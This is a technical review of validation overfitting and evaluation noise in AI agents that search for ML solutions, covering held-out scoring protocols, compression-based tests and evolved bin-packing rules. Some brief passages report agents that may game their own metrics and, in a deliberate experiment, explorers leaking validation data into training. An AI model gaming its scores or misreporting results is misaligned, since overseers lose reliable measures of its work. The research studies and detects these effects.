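1. Before the search begins, a random split divides the labeled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate and every repeat of the experiment uses the same split.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training part only.
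3. When the agent hands in a candidate, separate software scores it on the search part in a separate container and returns only the score.
4. After the search ends, the candidate with the best score on the third part becomes the submission.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent on 30 competitions of mixed difficulty, with three runs of 72 hours each. It used Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, each with its own worker that could run code and debug interactively. The final models never trained on the 20% of labels set aside for scoring, so the protocol had to make up for the loss of that training data.

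The main measure was the percentile rank on the human leaderboard. An entry in place $R$ out of $N$ gets $100 \times (N-R)/(N-1)$. Percentiles are steadier than medals, which depend on a cutoff. In the *MLE-World* (2026) experiments, 12 of 17 competitions never produced a gold medal, and one competition with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the gold medals. One search method's gold-medal rate was 9.8 points higher than another's, but its mean percentile was 4.4 points lower.

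The table shows the results of an ablation in which agents went back to making their own splits and reporting their own scores.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Mean percentile without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference in percentile points | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Medal rate with the protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
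| Medal rate without it | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the protocol with gains of 13.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, slightly less than the 15.0 and 19.7 in their table. They don't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is an uneven number of runs. Three runs on each of 30 competitions would make 90, but the medal rates without the protocol fit a total of 101, so some competitions may count more than others in one of the averages. This report uses the table's figures because a reader can recompute them. The choice matters little, since the standard error of each gain is about 5.5 points, assuming the two sets of runs are independent.

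With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent reached 81.5 at 24 hours and 83.1 at 72 hours. The best competing agent reached 72.7 at 24 hours on a single GPU.

### Noise or memorization

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work was caused by evaluation noise, not by agents memorizing their validation data. They argue that if the agent had overfitted to the search data, choosing the submission by its score on those data should give test results that worsen as the search goes on. Instead, test performance kept rising. Choosing by the score on a third, unseen part of the data was only marginally better. The remaining oracle gap was about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours.

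The rising test performance is the stronger part of this argument. The two selection rules could also give similar results if the whole population of candidates had drifted toward quirks of the search data, because selection on unseen data can only pick the best of the candidates the search produced. Drift large enough to cancel real progress would have made test performance plateau or decline, but smaller drift could have gone unnoticed while the visible score rose somewhat faster than the test score.

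The protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points at three hours, and the later differences are statistically indistinguishable from that. An effect almost fully present after three hours cannot come from damage that builds up over days of repeated selection, but it can come from bugs and inconsistent splits, which corrupt scores from the first candidate onward.

Sample size is also an unlikely explanation. Five-fold cross-validation scores every labeled example once, whereas the protocol's search score uses a tenth of them and should therefore be a noisier estimate of true performance. But the protocol scores all candidates on the same examples with the same code, so much of the error is shared and cancels when the search compares two candidates.

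The ablation can't show which fault caused the loss of 15 to 20 points, because it changes several things at once. Without the protocol, the agent controls the split, the scoring code and the reported number, and the same score guides the search and decides the submission. The comparison of the two selection rules isolates only the effect of using the same score for both, which was small. The rest of the loss could come from lucky splits, bugs, misread output or agents that gamed their own metric. Keeping a candidate because its split was lucky is a form of selection inflation, so "noise" and "overfitting" overlap here. The results are evidence specifically against memorization of a fixed validation set.

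It is also unclear how far the result explains the earlier experiments. AIRA2 used a different language model, more GPUs and more capable operators than the 2025 agents, and it was tested on different competitions. Without the protocol it also stagnated, but its percentile fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and its medal rate rose by one point. The ablation shows that unreliable scoring is enough to stall a search, but it doesn't reproduce the clear decline that Toledo and colleagues saw in their longest runs. They also warned that rankings based on three runs per competition are unstable and recommended at least ten, but the AIRA2 ablation has about three.

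Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute. They estimate that a conventional agent with one GPU can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day when the models are expensive to train. At that rate, eight GPUs would test at most about 480 in three days. Selecting the best of even 500 independent classifiers with 90% accuracy would inflate its score by only about 1.3 points on 5,000 search examples. These searches were probably too short to overfit a reasonably large search set by much.

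An agent can overfit to a small number of evaluator instances even when the scorer is consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had the results of six models, and its visible score was the average error when it predicted each of the six from the other five. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh model, which the search never used, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The scoring rule was the same throughout, so changing splits cannot explain the difference. One held-out model is a small test, but noise is unlikely to explain why the visible error nearly disappeared while the new model's error did not improve. Unlike AIRA2's agents, this agent could see the validation data.

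Bertran and colleagues tested for memorization more directly with compression experiments, which limited how much information about the validation data could reach the final solution.

### Enforced splits and newer agents

The framework in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) runs every experiment and shows the agent only validation results. After the search, it runs a single test, on the candidate with the best validation score. Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, worked on 18 research tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with 100 experiments per attempt.

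The benchmark measures improvement over a baseline as a share of the metric's possible range. Average test improvements ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. The average validation–test gap, the absolute difference between the improvements on the two sets, ranged from 0.025 for the best agent to 0.045 for an evolutionary one. This was 13% to 30% of an agent's average test improvement. A gap remains even when agents cannot alter the split. Across the 324 runs, the size of the gap had no statistically significant relationship with final performance.

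These gaps, too, reflect more than overfitting. They are absolute values, so a candidate that does unexpectedly well on the test set raises the average just as one that does badly would. Test data can also be harder than validation data. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, controls for this difference in difficulty by running a fixed reference design on both sets. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. Zou and colleagues have no comparable control and no condition in which agents score themselves, so their experiment cannot show how much the enforced split helped.

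Medal rates on MLE-bench have risen quickly. On all 75 competitions, Toledo and colleagues' greedy agent won medals in 31.6% of attempts with OpenAI's o3. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% after 24 hours, level with the best previous result, and 76.0% after 48 hours. The second day added four medals, for a total of 57, so longer search still improved test-set results, at least in this system. The language models may have seen solutions to these old competitions in training, which could have helped. Like the official leaderboard, the paper's comparison with earlier results excludes entries that used feedback from the test set.

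*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides independent evidence on whether consistent scoring matters. It compares several ways of organizing the search, each using the language model GLM 5.2, one GPU and 24 hours. The agents reported their own validation scores. When the agent started afresh for each candidate and submitted the one with the best reported score, the result was 6.8 percentile points below the oracle's choice. When a single session worked for the whole 24 hours, the gap was 1.9 points.

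Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the long session did better because it reused the same validation code across attempts. If so, an agent can get much of the benefit of consistent evaluation without an external scorer. They did not isolate this cause, though, and independent attempts probably vary more, which lets an oracle gain more from chance differences between them.

Running several sessions in parallel widened the gap again. On a set of 14 competitions, one long session reached a percentile of 66.5, against 69.3 for the oracle. Three sessions sharing the same hardware reached 67.8, against 71.8. When the three could also message each other, the candidate with the best reported score reached only 58.9, against 68.6 for the oracle. The sessions had produced good candidates, but selecting by validation score missed them.

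## Testing whether a gain survives without the validation data

A gap between validation and test scores can come from faulty scoring, a lucky split, a harder test set or a solution fitted to the validation examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu looked for the last cause by asking how much information is needed to reproduce a winning solution's result. If a few words can describe the solution's strategy, and a second agent can use them to get the same result without the validation data, then the strategy can contain little information about the validation set.

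### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose an agent reaches 94% accuracy on 5,000 validation images with ten classes. If it trained a small network with certain settings, a one-sentence message describing them may be enough for someone else to repeat the result. If it memorized the answers, the message would have to contain up to 5,000 labels, or about 16,600 bits.

The idea goes back to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), which imagines an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and knows only what was discovered before then. A model's description length is the fewest bits this referee needs to reproduce it. Arora and Zhang estimated 426 bits for ResNet-152, an image classifier, assuming the referee already knew the methods of the earlier AlexNet. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images, and their bound puts its true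 error rate at no more than 7.39%.

Bertran and colleagues replaced the imaginary referee with a language-model agent, the reproducer. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, every possible prompt leads to one particular model, whatever the validation set contains. The guarantee for candidates fixed in advance therefore applies to all these models at once. If the prompt has $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ of them, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ each satisfies

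$$|R(h) - \hat{R}_{\text{val}}(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ and $\hat{R}_{\text{val}}$ are the true and validation error rates and $n$ is the number of validation examples.

The bound is loose for prompts of realistic length. A prompt of 32 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 532 bits. At 95% confidence, the bound then allows an error of 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. The calculation treats gibberish and sensible instructions as equally likely. Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting prompts by their probability under a language model, which would tighten the bound, but leave this to future work. Their case for output compression therefore rests mainly on experiments.

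### Output compression

The first experiment limits what can leave the search:

1. An explorer agent edits a training script, submits each trained model to a scoring program and sees only its validation score. It continues for up to several hundred rounds, and every new best model counts as a checkpoint.
2. For each checkpoint, a compressor agent reads the explorer's logs and code and writes a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. Software cuts off anything longer. In up to four rounds of checks, other agents look for missing details and write trial code from the prompt to find ambiguities.
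3. A fresh reproducer agent receives the prompt, the training data and some starter code. It has neither the explorer's code nor the validation data, and it may not try out different random seeds or settings.
4. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the validation set and on a holdout set that no agent has seen.

All the agents were Claude Opus. The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, training an image-generating diffusion model, training a language model, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Most prompts read like a note between colleagues. The one for film reviews, for example, lists a pretrained model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. But for the language model, the compressor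 resorted to shorthand that starts "12L 768 6h128 rope".

A reproduction counted as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. The reproducers succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32 tokens and at the same number with 64. Two failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, where the short prompts left out necessary details. The explorer's validation and holdout results stayed close together on all eight tasks.

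A language model's training covers a lot of machine learning, so a reproducer might do well without any instructions. Bertran and colleagues tested this with blank prompts on six of the tasks. The results were close to the explorer's first checkpoint and well short of its later ones. On the gene-expression task, for example, blank prompts averaged 61.8% accuracy, while a search with one-bit feedback ended at 74.9%. The prompts for later checkpoints must have contained useful information.

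However, the 5% allowance is too generous for some tasks. On the income task, accuracy was 79.2% with blank prompts and 81.9% after the one-bit search. That is a relative difference of 3.4%, so a reproducer with a blank prompt would probably have passed. The same is true of the film reviews, where the accuracies were 91.1% and 94.3%. The actual reproducers usually came closer than the criterion required, but the count of 38 out of 41 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

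The theorem also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's model may have benefited from luck, such as a favorable random seed that the prompt doesn't mention. If the two models perform about equally well, the explorer's strategy is probably compressible, but the theorem still provides no guarantee for the explorer's score.

### One-bit feedback

The second experiment, input compression, limits what the explorer can learn from the validation set. After each submission, the explorer receives one bit, which indicates whether the model beat the best so far. Blum and Hardt's original Ladder instead publishes a rounded score after each clear improvement. Bertran and colleagues ran the search three times on each task with one-bit feedback and three times with full scores. On all eight tasks, the explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as those with full scores, or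 slightly better. Bertran and colleagues think one bit is enough because the agents often choose between very different strategies with large effects.

This restriction gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. The proof imagines replaying the search with every possible sequence of answers:

1. Before the search, the researchers set a maximum of $T$ submissions and $K$ improvements.
2. With the training data and random choices fixed, the answers alone determine what the explorer does. Each sequence of answers therefore leads to one model, which does not depend on the validation set in any other way.
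3. The first submission always counts as an improvement. If a model is the $j$-th improvement, the other $j-1$ improvements up to and including it must fall among the remaining $T-1$ submissions. There are $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ ways to place them.
4. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to these models. Each of the $K$ possible checkpoints gets an equal share, $\delta/K$, of the permitted probability of failure.

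With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation score of every improvement is within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2K\binom{T-1}{j-1}/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Bertran and colleagues set $T=50$, $K=7$ and $\delta=0.05$. At the first checkpoint there is only one possible sequence, and with 5,000 validation examples the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(280)/10{,}000}$, or 2.4 percentage points. At the seventh there are $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, and the margin is 4.7 points.

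Without the limit on improvements, the margin would be 6.2 points. As with Gallego's bound, most of the benefit comes from withholding exact scores.

For classification tasks, the margin can be smaller because a measured accuracy near 94% varies less than one near 50%. The next table gives both margins for each task's last checkpoint, in percentage points. The margins in the last column are asymmetric, and the table shows the wider side.

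| Task | Validation examples | Improvements | Final accuracy | General margin | Margin adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.35 | 2.07 |
| Income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 4.70 | 2.50 |

On these five tasks, the measured gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins. The guarantee does not hold if someone chooses the two limits after seeing how the search went.

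A margin of error on each score doesn't show that every recorded improvement is real, because a model earns a "yes" even if it gets only one more validation image right than the previous best. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a significance test to each decision. Its system, REUSE, reveals to the search only which candidate was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. With a probability the user chooses, every accepted change is a true improvement. Sun and colleagues argue that earlier methods which restrict feedback ignore the information in the decisions themselves. This criticism doesn't apply to the one-bit bound, which counts every possible sequence of decisions. The bound limits the error of each score, whereas REUSE tests the difference between a new model and the one it would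 replace.

On a forest-cover prediction task, REUSE and ordinary search each ran for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. Ordinary search accepted the candidate with the largest gain on 2,000 reused examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of its roughly 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of which improved performance on the held-out examples. But the final models were almost equally good, with true gains of 7.04 points for ordinary search and 7.02 for REUSE. Ordinary search overstated its final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 reused examples and by 0.15 with 10,000. Although about a fifth of the changes it accepted were mistakes, they did little damage, which is consistent with the small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found.

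### Overfitting on purpose

The compression test is useful only if short prompts fail to reproduce overfitted results, so Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting. They gave the explorer the labeled validation examples and told it to maximize the validation score regardless of the consequences. On several tasks they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, for example, they cut the set from 5,000 images to 200 and introduced 10% label noise.

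Some explorers soon began mixing the validation examples into the training set, and others began using them for a final round of training. Validation scores kept rising while holdout results stalled or fell. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result.

The compressor then had 128 tokens to describe each strategy to a reproducer that had no validation data. A reproduction counted as failed if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. Reproduction failed at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

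The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it seems, because an explorer that trains on the validation examples has an advantage that a reproducer without them cannot copy, however good the prompt is. If the reproducer does about as well as the explorer on holdout data, a gap of more than 10% will almost automatically exceed the 5% threshold. The experiment confirms that a short prompt can't convey blatant memorization, but it provides little evidence about mild overfitting.

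Ordinary selection inflation would be too small to trigger the alarm. If an explorer scores 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a reproducer can score as low as 89.5% and still pass, but picking the best of 100 equally good classifiers inflates its score by only about one percentage point on 5,000 images. In the normal runs, the small gaps between validation and holdout scores ruled out substantial overfitting, and measuring those gaps required a holdout set.

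A failed reproduction is also ambiguous. The six false alarms and the three failures in the normal runs show that a prompt can omit too much. A longer prompt can help distinguish such omissions from overfitting, because a genuine strategy should become reproducible when the compressor has room for the missing details.

### What the reproducer already knows

Both experiments assume that information about the validation data reaches the final model only through the channel the researchers control, but pretraining could provide another route. Arora and Zhang would not let a description simply call for "batch normalization", a technique for stabilizing training that appeared after the ImageNet test set. Researchers may have adopted it partly because it did well on that set, so the referee must not know about it. But one of the CIFAR-10 prompts mentions batch normalization, and the reproducer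 understood it immediately. Counting only the tokens in the prompt leaves out whatever the language model has learned from years of research on the same images.

The holdout results can't show whether the field has tuned its methods to the standard test images. For the classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation data at random into a validation half and a holdout half. Any such tuning to the CIFAR-10 test images would raise the scores on both halves equally and leave no gap between them. The replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest that this tuning has done little harm so far, but that evidence is separate from the compression experiments.

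Bertran and colleagues argue against contamination on the grounds that the explorers needed many rounds to find their best models and that reproduction got worse when the prompts became very short. Both findings make it unlikely that the language model had simply memorized a winning solution, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that it had learned which methods suit these particular datasets. The gene-expression task is more convincing because the researchers generated its data themselves and the reproducers succeeded at all four checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues also suggest repeating the tests on datasets collected after a model's training data ends.

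### Few instances, long searches and other distributions

Whether a description counts as short depends on the amount of validation data. Most of the main experiments used 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), GEPA, a system that evolves prompts, selected among its candidates with 16 examples. On two text-classification tasks, the validation scores implied gains of 25 points, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real ones 0.8 and 1.9. Specifying one of the 114 candidates in the 16-example run on the first task takes only seven bits, but with so few examples the bound allows an error of 51 points even if all the candidates had existed in advance.

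The problem is more severe when the search measures a GPU program's speed on four input sizes. A 32-token prompt is long enough to list all four and include an instruction to special-case each. A reproducer that followed the prompt exactly could write a program that matches the original's gain on those sizes and its poor performance on others.

Longer searches also weaken the guarantee. The one-bit margin for 5,000 examples rises from 4.7 to 7.1 points if the search makes 5,000 submissions instead of 50 and the number of improvements stays at seven. If 50 of the 5,000 submissions are improvements, the margin reaches about 17 points. The explorers in the output experiment stopped after several hundred rounds at most, so their small gaps don't show what would happen after many thousands.

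An attacker can exploit even sparse feedback. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, submitted thousands of programs that assigned each benchmark question at random to one of two language models. They kept the programs that set a new record, which one-bit feedback is enough to identify, and combined them by majority vote. On average over four benchmarks, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard instead released the separate task scores of every program that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

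Even a perfect reproduction on plenty of data shows only that a strategy works on the distribution that supplied the validation set. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent spent 300 rounds editing the code that trains or prompts small language models. Its gains on the metric that guided the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times its gains on related tests from other datasets. In one task, the agent improved a model's accuracy by 11.7 points on grade-school math problems, but by only about 4.4 points on science questions and harder math. A control that drew its edits at random from a fixed collection gained 5.6 points on the original problems and about 4.1 on the other tests, so the adaptive search doubled the gain on the original problems but added almost nothing on the others.

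He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overfitting, but their comparison tests all came from other datasets, so the cause could also be specialization to grade-school problems. Telling the two apart would require fresh problems of the original kind. In either case, the compression test would probably have missed the shortfall, because the agent made changes it could describe in a sentence, such as a new learning rate. A reproducer could repeat them from a short prompt and get the same gain on the original problems and the same weakness on the others.

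## Bin-packing heuristics evolved on fixed instances

Bin packing makes it easier to tell overfitting from specialization, because a researcher can generate any number of new item lists, either from the original distribution or with different item sizes, list lengths and bin capacities.

### FunSearch's two packing rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve two bin-packing rules, now known as c12 and c14. Both searches started from best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. The search for c12 used 20 lists of 120 items, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. The search for c14 used five lists of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution and bins of capacity 100.

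The tests of c12 used OR1 to OR4, four sets of 20 lists from a public benchmark library. Item sizes and bin capacity are the same as in the search, but the lists grow from 120 items in OR1 to 1,000 in OR4. The tests of c14 used Weibull lists of up to 100,000 items. The next table shows the published excess over a lower bound on the number of bins, and a rough conversion to bins per list based on average item size.

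| Test lists | Best fit | Evolved rule | Best fit, excess bins | Evolved rule, excess bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items (OR1) | 5.81% | 5.30% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Uniform, 250 items (OR2) | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6 | 4 |
| Uniform, 500 items (OR3) | 5.37% | 3.11% | 11 | 6 |
| Uniform, 1,000 items (OR4) | 4.94% | 2.47% | 20 | 10 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% | 80 | 14 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 3.90% | 0.32% | 157 | 13 |
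| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% | 1,500 | 12 |

c12 saves only about a quarter of a bin per list on lists of 120 items, the length used in the search, but about ten bins on lists of 1,000 items. A distribution shift can therefore also increase a gain. The excess of c14 stays at about 13 bins at any list length, so it is large relative to the total on short lists and becomes negligible as lists grow.

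Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the Weibull search ten separate times. The heuristic from every search beat best fit, and the average excess was 0.44% on lists of 10,000 items. They also excluded functions that use the number of bins, so that the rule would work on longer lists and not specialize to the lengths used in the search.

### How c12 packs an item

The program for c12 is short enough that Herrmann and Pallez read it line by line. It scores each bin only by the space that would remain after adding the item.

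| Units that would remain | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first of them if there is a tie. An empty bin is always available. Since no item is larger than 100, an empty bin would have at least 50 units left and therefore scores 0.99. A bin with a score below 0.99 never gets the item, so c12 in effect follows two instructions:

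1. If the item would leave 7 units or fewer in some bin, put it in the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, put it in the first bin that would have at least 22 units left, opening a new bin if necessary.

Herrmann and Pallez programmed this simplified version and ran it on 1,000 lists. It used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of them and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest.

The rule works because no item is smaller than 20, so a space of 8 to 19 units will stay empty, and a space of 20 or 21 probably will too. Suppose two open bins have 55 and 70 units left and an item of size 40 arrives. Best fit chooses the bin with 55 and leaves 15 units that no later item can use. With c12, the item goes into the other bin and leaves 30 units, enough for another small item. The bin with 55 units stays available for an item of size 48 to 55, which would fill or nearly fill it. About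 one item in ten is in that range.

c12 leaves several bins half-filled when the list ends. Its savings outweigh this waste only on long lists, so it loses to best fit on lists of fewer than about 90 items.

The rule fails when small items are common. With 600 items of size 10 and bins of capacity 150, best fit puts 15 items in each bin and uses 40 bins. Under c12, a bin has 30 units left after its twelfth item. A thirteenth would leave 20 units, enough for two more items, but c12 avoids leaving gaps in that range, so it puts the item in a new bin. It therefore packs 12 items per bin and uses 50 bins, 25% more than best fit.

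Sizes within the original range can cause a larger failure. If every item has size 65, two fit in a bin and leave 20 units. Because c12 never leaves 20 units, it puts each item in its own bin and uses twice as many bins as best fit. In the original mix of sizes, a bin with 85 units left soon receives an item that suits it better. The values 7 and 21 in the program therefore fit the distribution of sizes, and nothing in the program refers to the particular lists used in the search.

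### How c14 packs an item

The code of c14 is shorter but harder to understand. For an item of size $s$ and a bin of capacity $c$ with $b$ units left, it computes

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}.$$

It then reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. This last step makes the choice depend partly on the order in which the program happens to store the bins.

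Herrmann and Pallez could not work out c14's behavior from its formula, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. They found that c14 approximately follows a simple rule. If an item fills a bin exactly, c14 puts it there. If not, c14 uses the emptiest open bin as long as more than about 20 units would remain. Otherwise, it opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and c14's decisions differ noticeably from this description.

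Even so, c14 seems to rely on the same principle as c12. Only about 8% of items in this Weibull distribution are smaller than 20, so a small leftover space is usually wasted. c14 also has a larger disadvantage than c12 on short lists, as one would expect from a fixed overhead of about 13 bins.

### Results on twelve other datasets

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five classical ones on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. The evolved rules were c12, c14, another FunSearch rule for uniform sizes (FS2), and two from Evolution of Heuristics, the later system that needed about 2,000 candidates. The classical rules included first fit, best fit and worst fit. Some datasets came from a version of the problem in which all items are known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items in those lists.

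The FunSearch rules kept their lead over best fit on the distributions used in the search. On OR4, the excess of c12 was 2.47%, half of best fit's 4.94%. On lists of 5,000 items, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.69% for c14, almost the same as the original 0.68%. Best fit's results differed slightly from the original ones, which shows that the lists were not the same.

Across the 12 datasets, however, best fit ranked first and had the lowest excess on ten. The runner-up, c12, did not win any dataset outright. The worst rule on every dataset was c14, with an average excess of 113.21%, compared with 5.85% for best fit. One of the datasets contained Weibull lists of a million items with the familiar bin capacity of 100, and only the Weibull parameters were different.

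c12's second place is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Its thresholds of 7 and 21 units do not scale with bin capacity, which is at least 1,000 in nine of the 12 datasets and reaches 1.5 million in one. In such large bins an item rarely leaves a space of 21 units or less, so the evolved part of the rule rarely applies and does little harm, and c12 behaves almost exactly like first fit. Large capacities may also explain some of c14's failures, since exact fits become rare when sizes run into the thousands, but Sim and colleagues did not test this.

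These results suggest that the heuristics specialize to a distribution much more than they memorize instances. The gap between the visible score and the expected score on fresh lists, $V - E_P$, is small, but the loss from a change of distribution, $E_P - E_Q$, can be very large.

The search used only five evaluator instances, but each was a list of 5,000 items. Each rule therefore made 25,000 packing decisions, and luck in individual decisions largely averaged out. The search had plenty of data, but all of it came from one distribution of item sizes.

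### Retuning and evolved test lists

The evolved programs contain constants, such as the 7 and 21 in c12, and Sim and colleagues checked whether better values would help. They used irace, a standard program for tuning algorithms, with 5,000 evaluations on five new lists from each rule's original distribution. Over the whole suite, the tuned rules' average excess changed by no more than 2.5%, and c12 got worse. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are too specialized for any amount of tuning to fix.

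The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because tuning on the original distribution doesn't select for constants that suit another one. A fair test would tune the rules separately for each new distribution.

The retuning also shows how unreliable a few short lists can be. On OR4, the excess of c12 rose from 2.47% to 5.16% after tuning, which is worse than best fit. If the five tuning lists had 120 items each, they needed about 48 bins apiece, so a single bin on one list changed the average excess by 0.4 percentage points, nearly as much as c12's original advantage of 0.5 points at that length. The tuner may have picked constants that happened to do well on the five lists, or it may have failed to find any as good as the original ones. Scores on the tuning lists would show which happened, but Sim and colleagues report only the test results.

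In another experiment, an evolutionary algorithm evolved the lists instead of the rules. For each rule, it searched for lists that the rule packed into fewer bins than any other rule did. It drew item sizes uniformly from 20 to 100 and changed their order. It found 100 such lists for every rule except next fit, a weak classical rule that keeps only one bin open.

Sim and colleagues then used instance space analysis, describing each of the 900 lists by ten statistical features and projecting them onto a two-dimensional map. The lists won by evolved rules were mostly separate from those won by classical rules, and each of the three rules evolved on Weibull lists had its own region. The lists won by c12 overlapped with those won by best fit. Some separation is expected because the algorithm had selected lists that had a single winner.

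Comparing each rule on the lists it did not win is more informative, so the next table shows how often each came within 1% of the winner's number of bins on those lists.

| Rule | Evolved lists, sizes 20 to 100 | Lists from the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 12% | 40% |
| c12 | 20% | 30% |
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| c14 | 0% | 0.07% |

On the evolved lists, c12 and FS2, the two FunSearch rules for uniform sizes, did better than best fit, even though the algorithm had arranged each list to favor some other rule. The item sizes still came from the distribution on which FunSearch had evolved both rules. When the sizes changed as well, best fit did better. The two rules' advantage thus held under unusual orderings but depended on the distribution of sizes.

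### A replacement with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez reduced the idea behind c12 and c14 to a family of rules with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

1. If an item would leave at most $a$ units in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins that would have at least about $b$ units left, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

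For the uniform distribution, the best combination tested was $a=5$ and $b=24$ with first fit in the second step. On average it used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull distribution, $a=1$ and $b=21$ with worst fit used 0.12% fewer bins than c14 and 3.39% fewer than best fit. The 0.12% lead could be partly inflated because these thresholds were selected as the best of many combinations. But several other combinations did almost as well, so the simple rule at least matches c14.

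Finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from a language model. The two-threshold rules also did better than c12, c14 and the Evolution of Heuristics rule on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried. However, they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the constants in the evolved rules unchanged, and a two-threshold rule with fixed thresholds is as specialized as c12.

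It also has the same weaknesses. Herrmann and Pallez say that in the worst case it uses $c/(c-b)$ times the optimal number of bins, which is 1.19 times for a capacity of 150 and $b=24$. That figure comes from an example with very small items and is too low as a general limit. With these thresholds, a list of items of size 65 still takes twice the optimal number of bins.

Researchers dispute whether FunSearch made a discovery here. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that it had found better algorithms for "well-studied distributions of interest" and that its programs tend to be interpretable. They also described the main idea behind the evolved rules, which is to choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing for a uniform distribution with a minimum size above zero, or for a Weibull distribution. They argue that beating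 best fit on an unstudied problem is weak evidence of a mathematical discovery. They add that nobody could have predicted the performance of c14 from its code.

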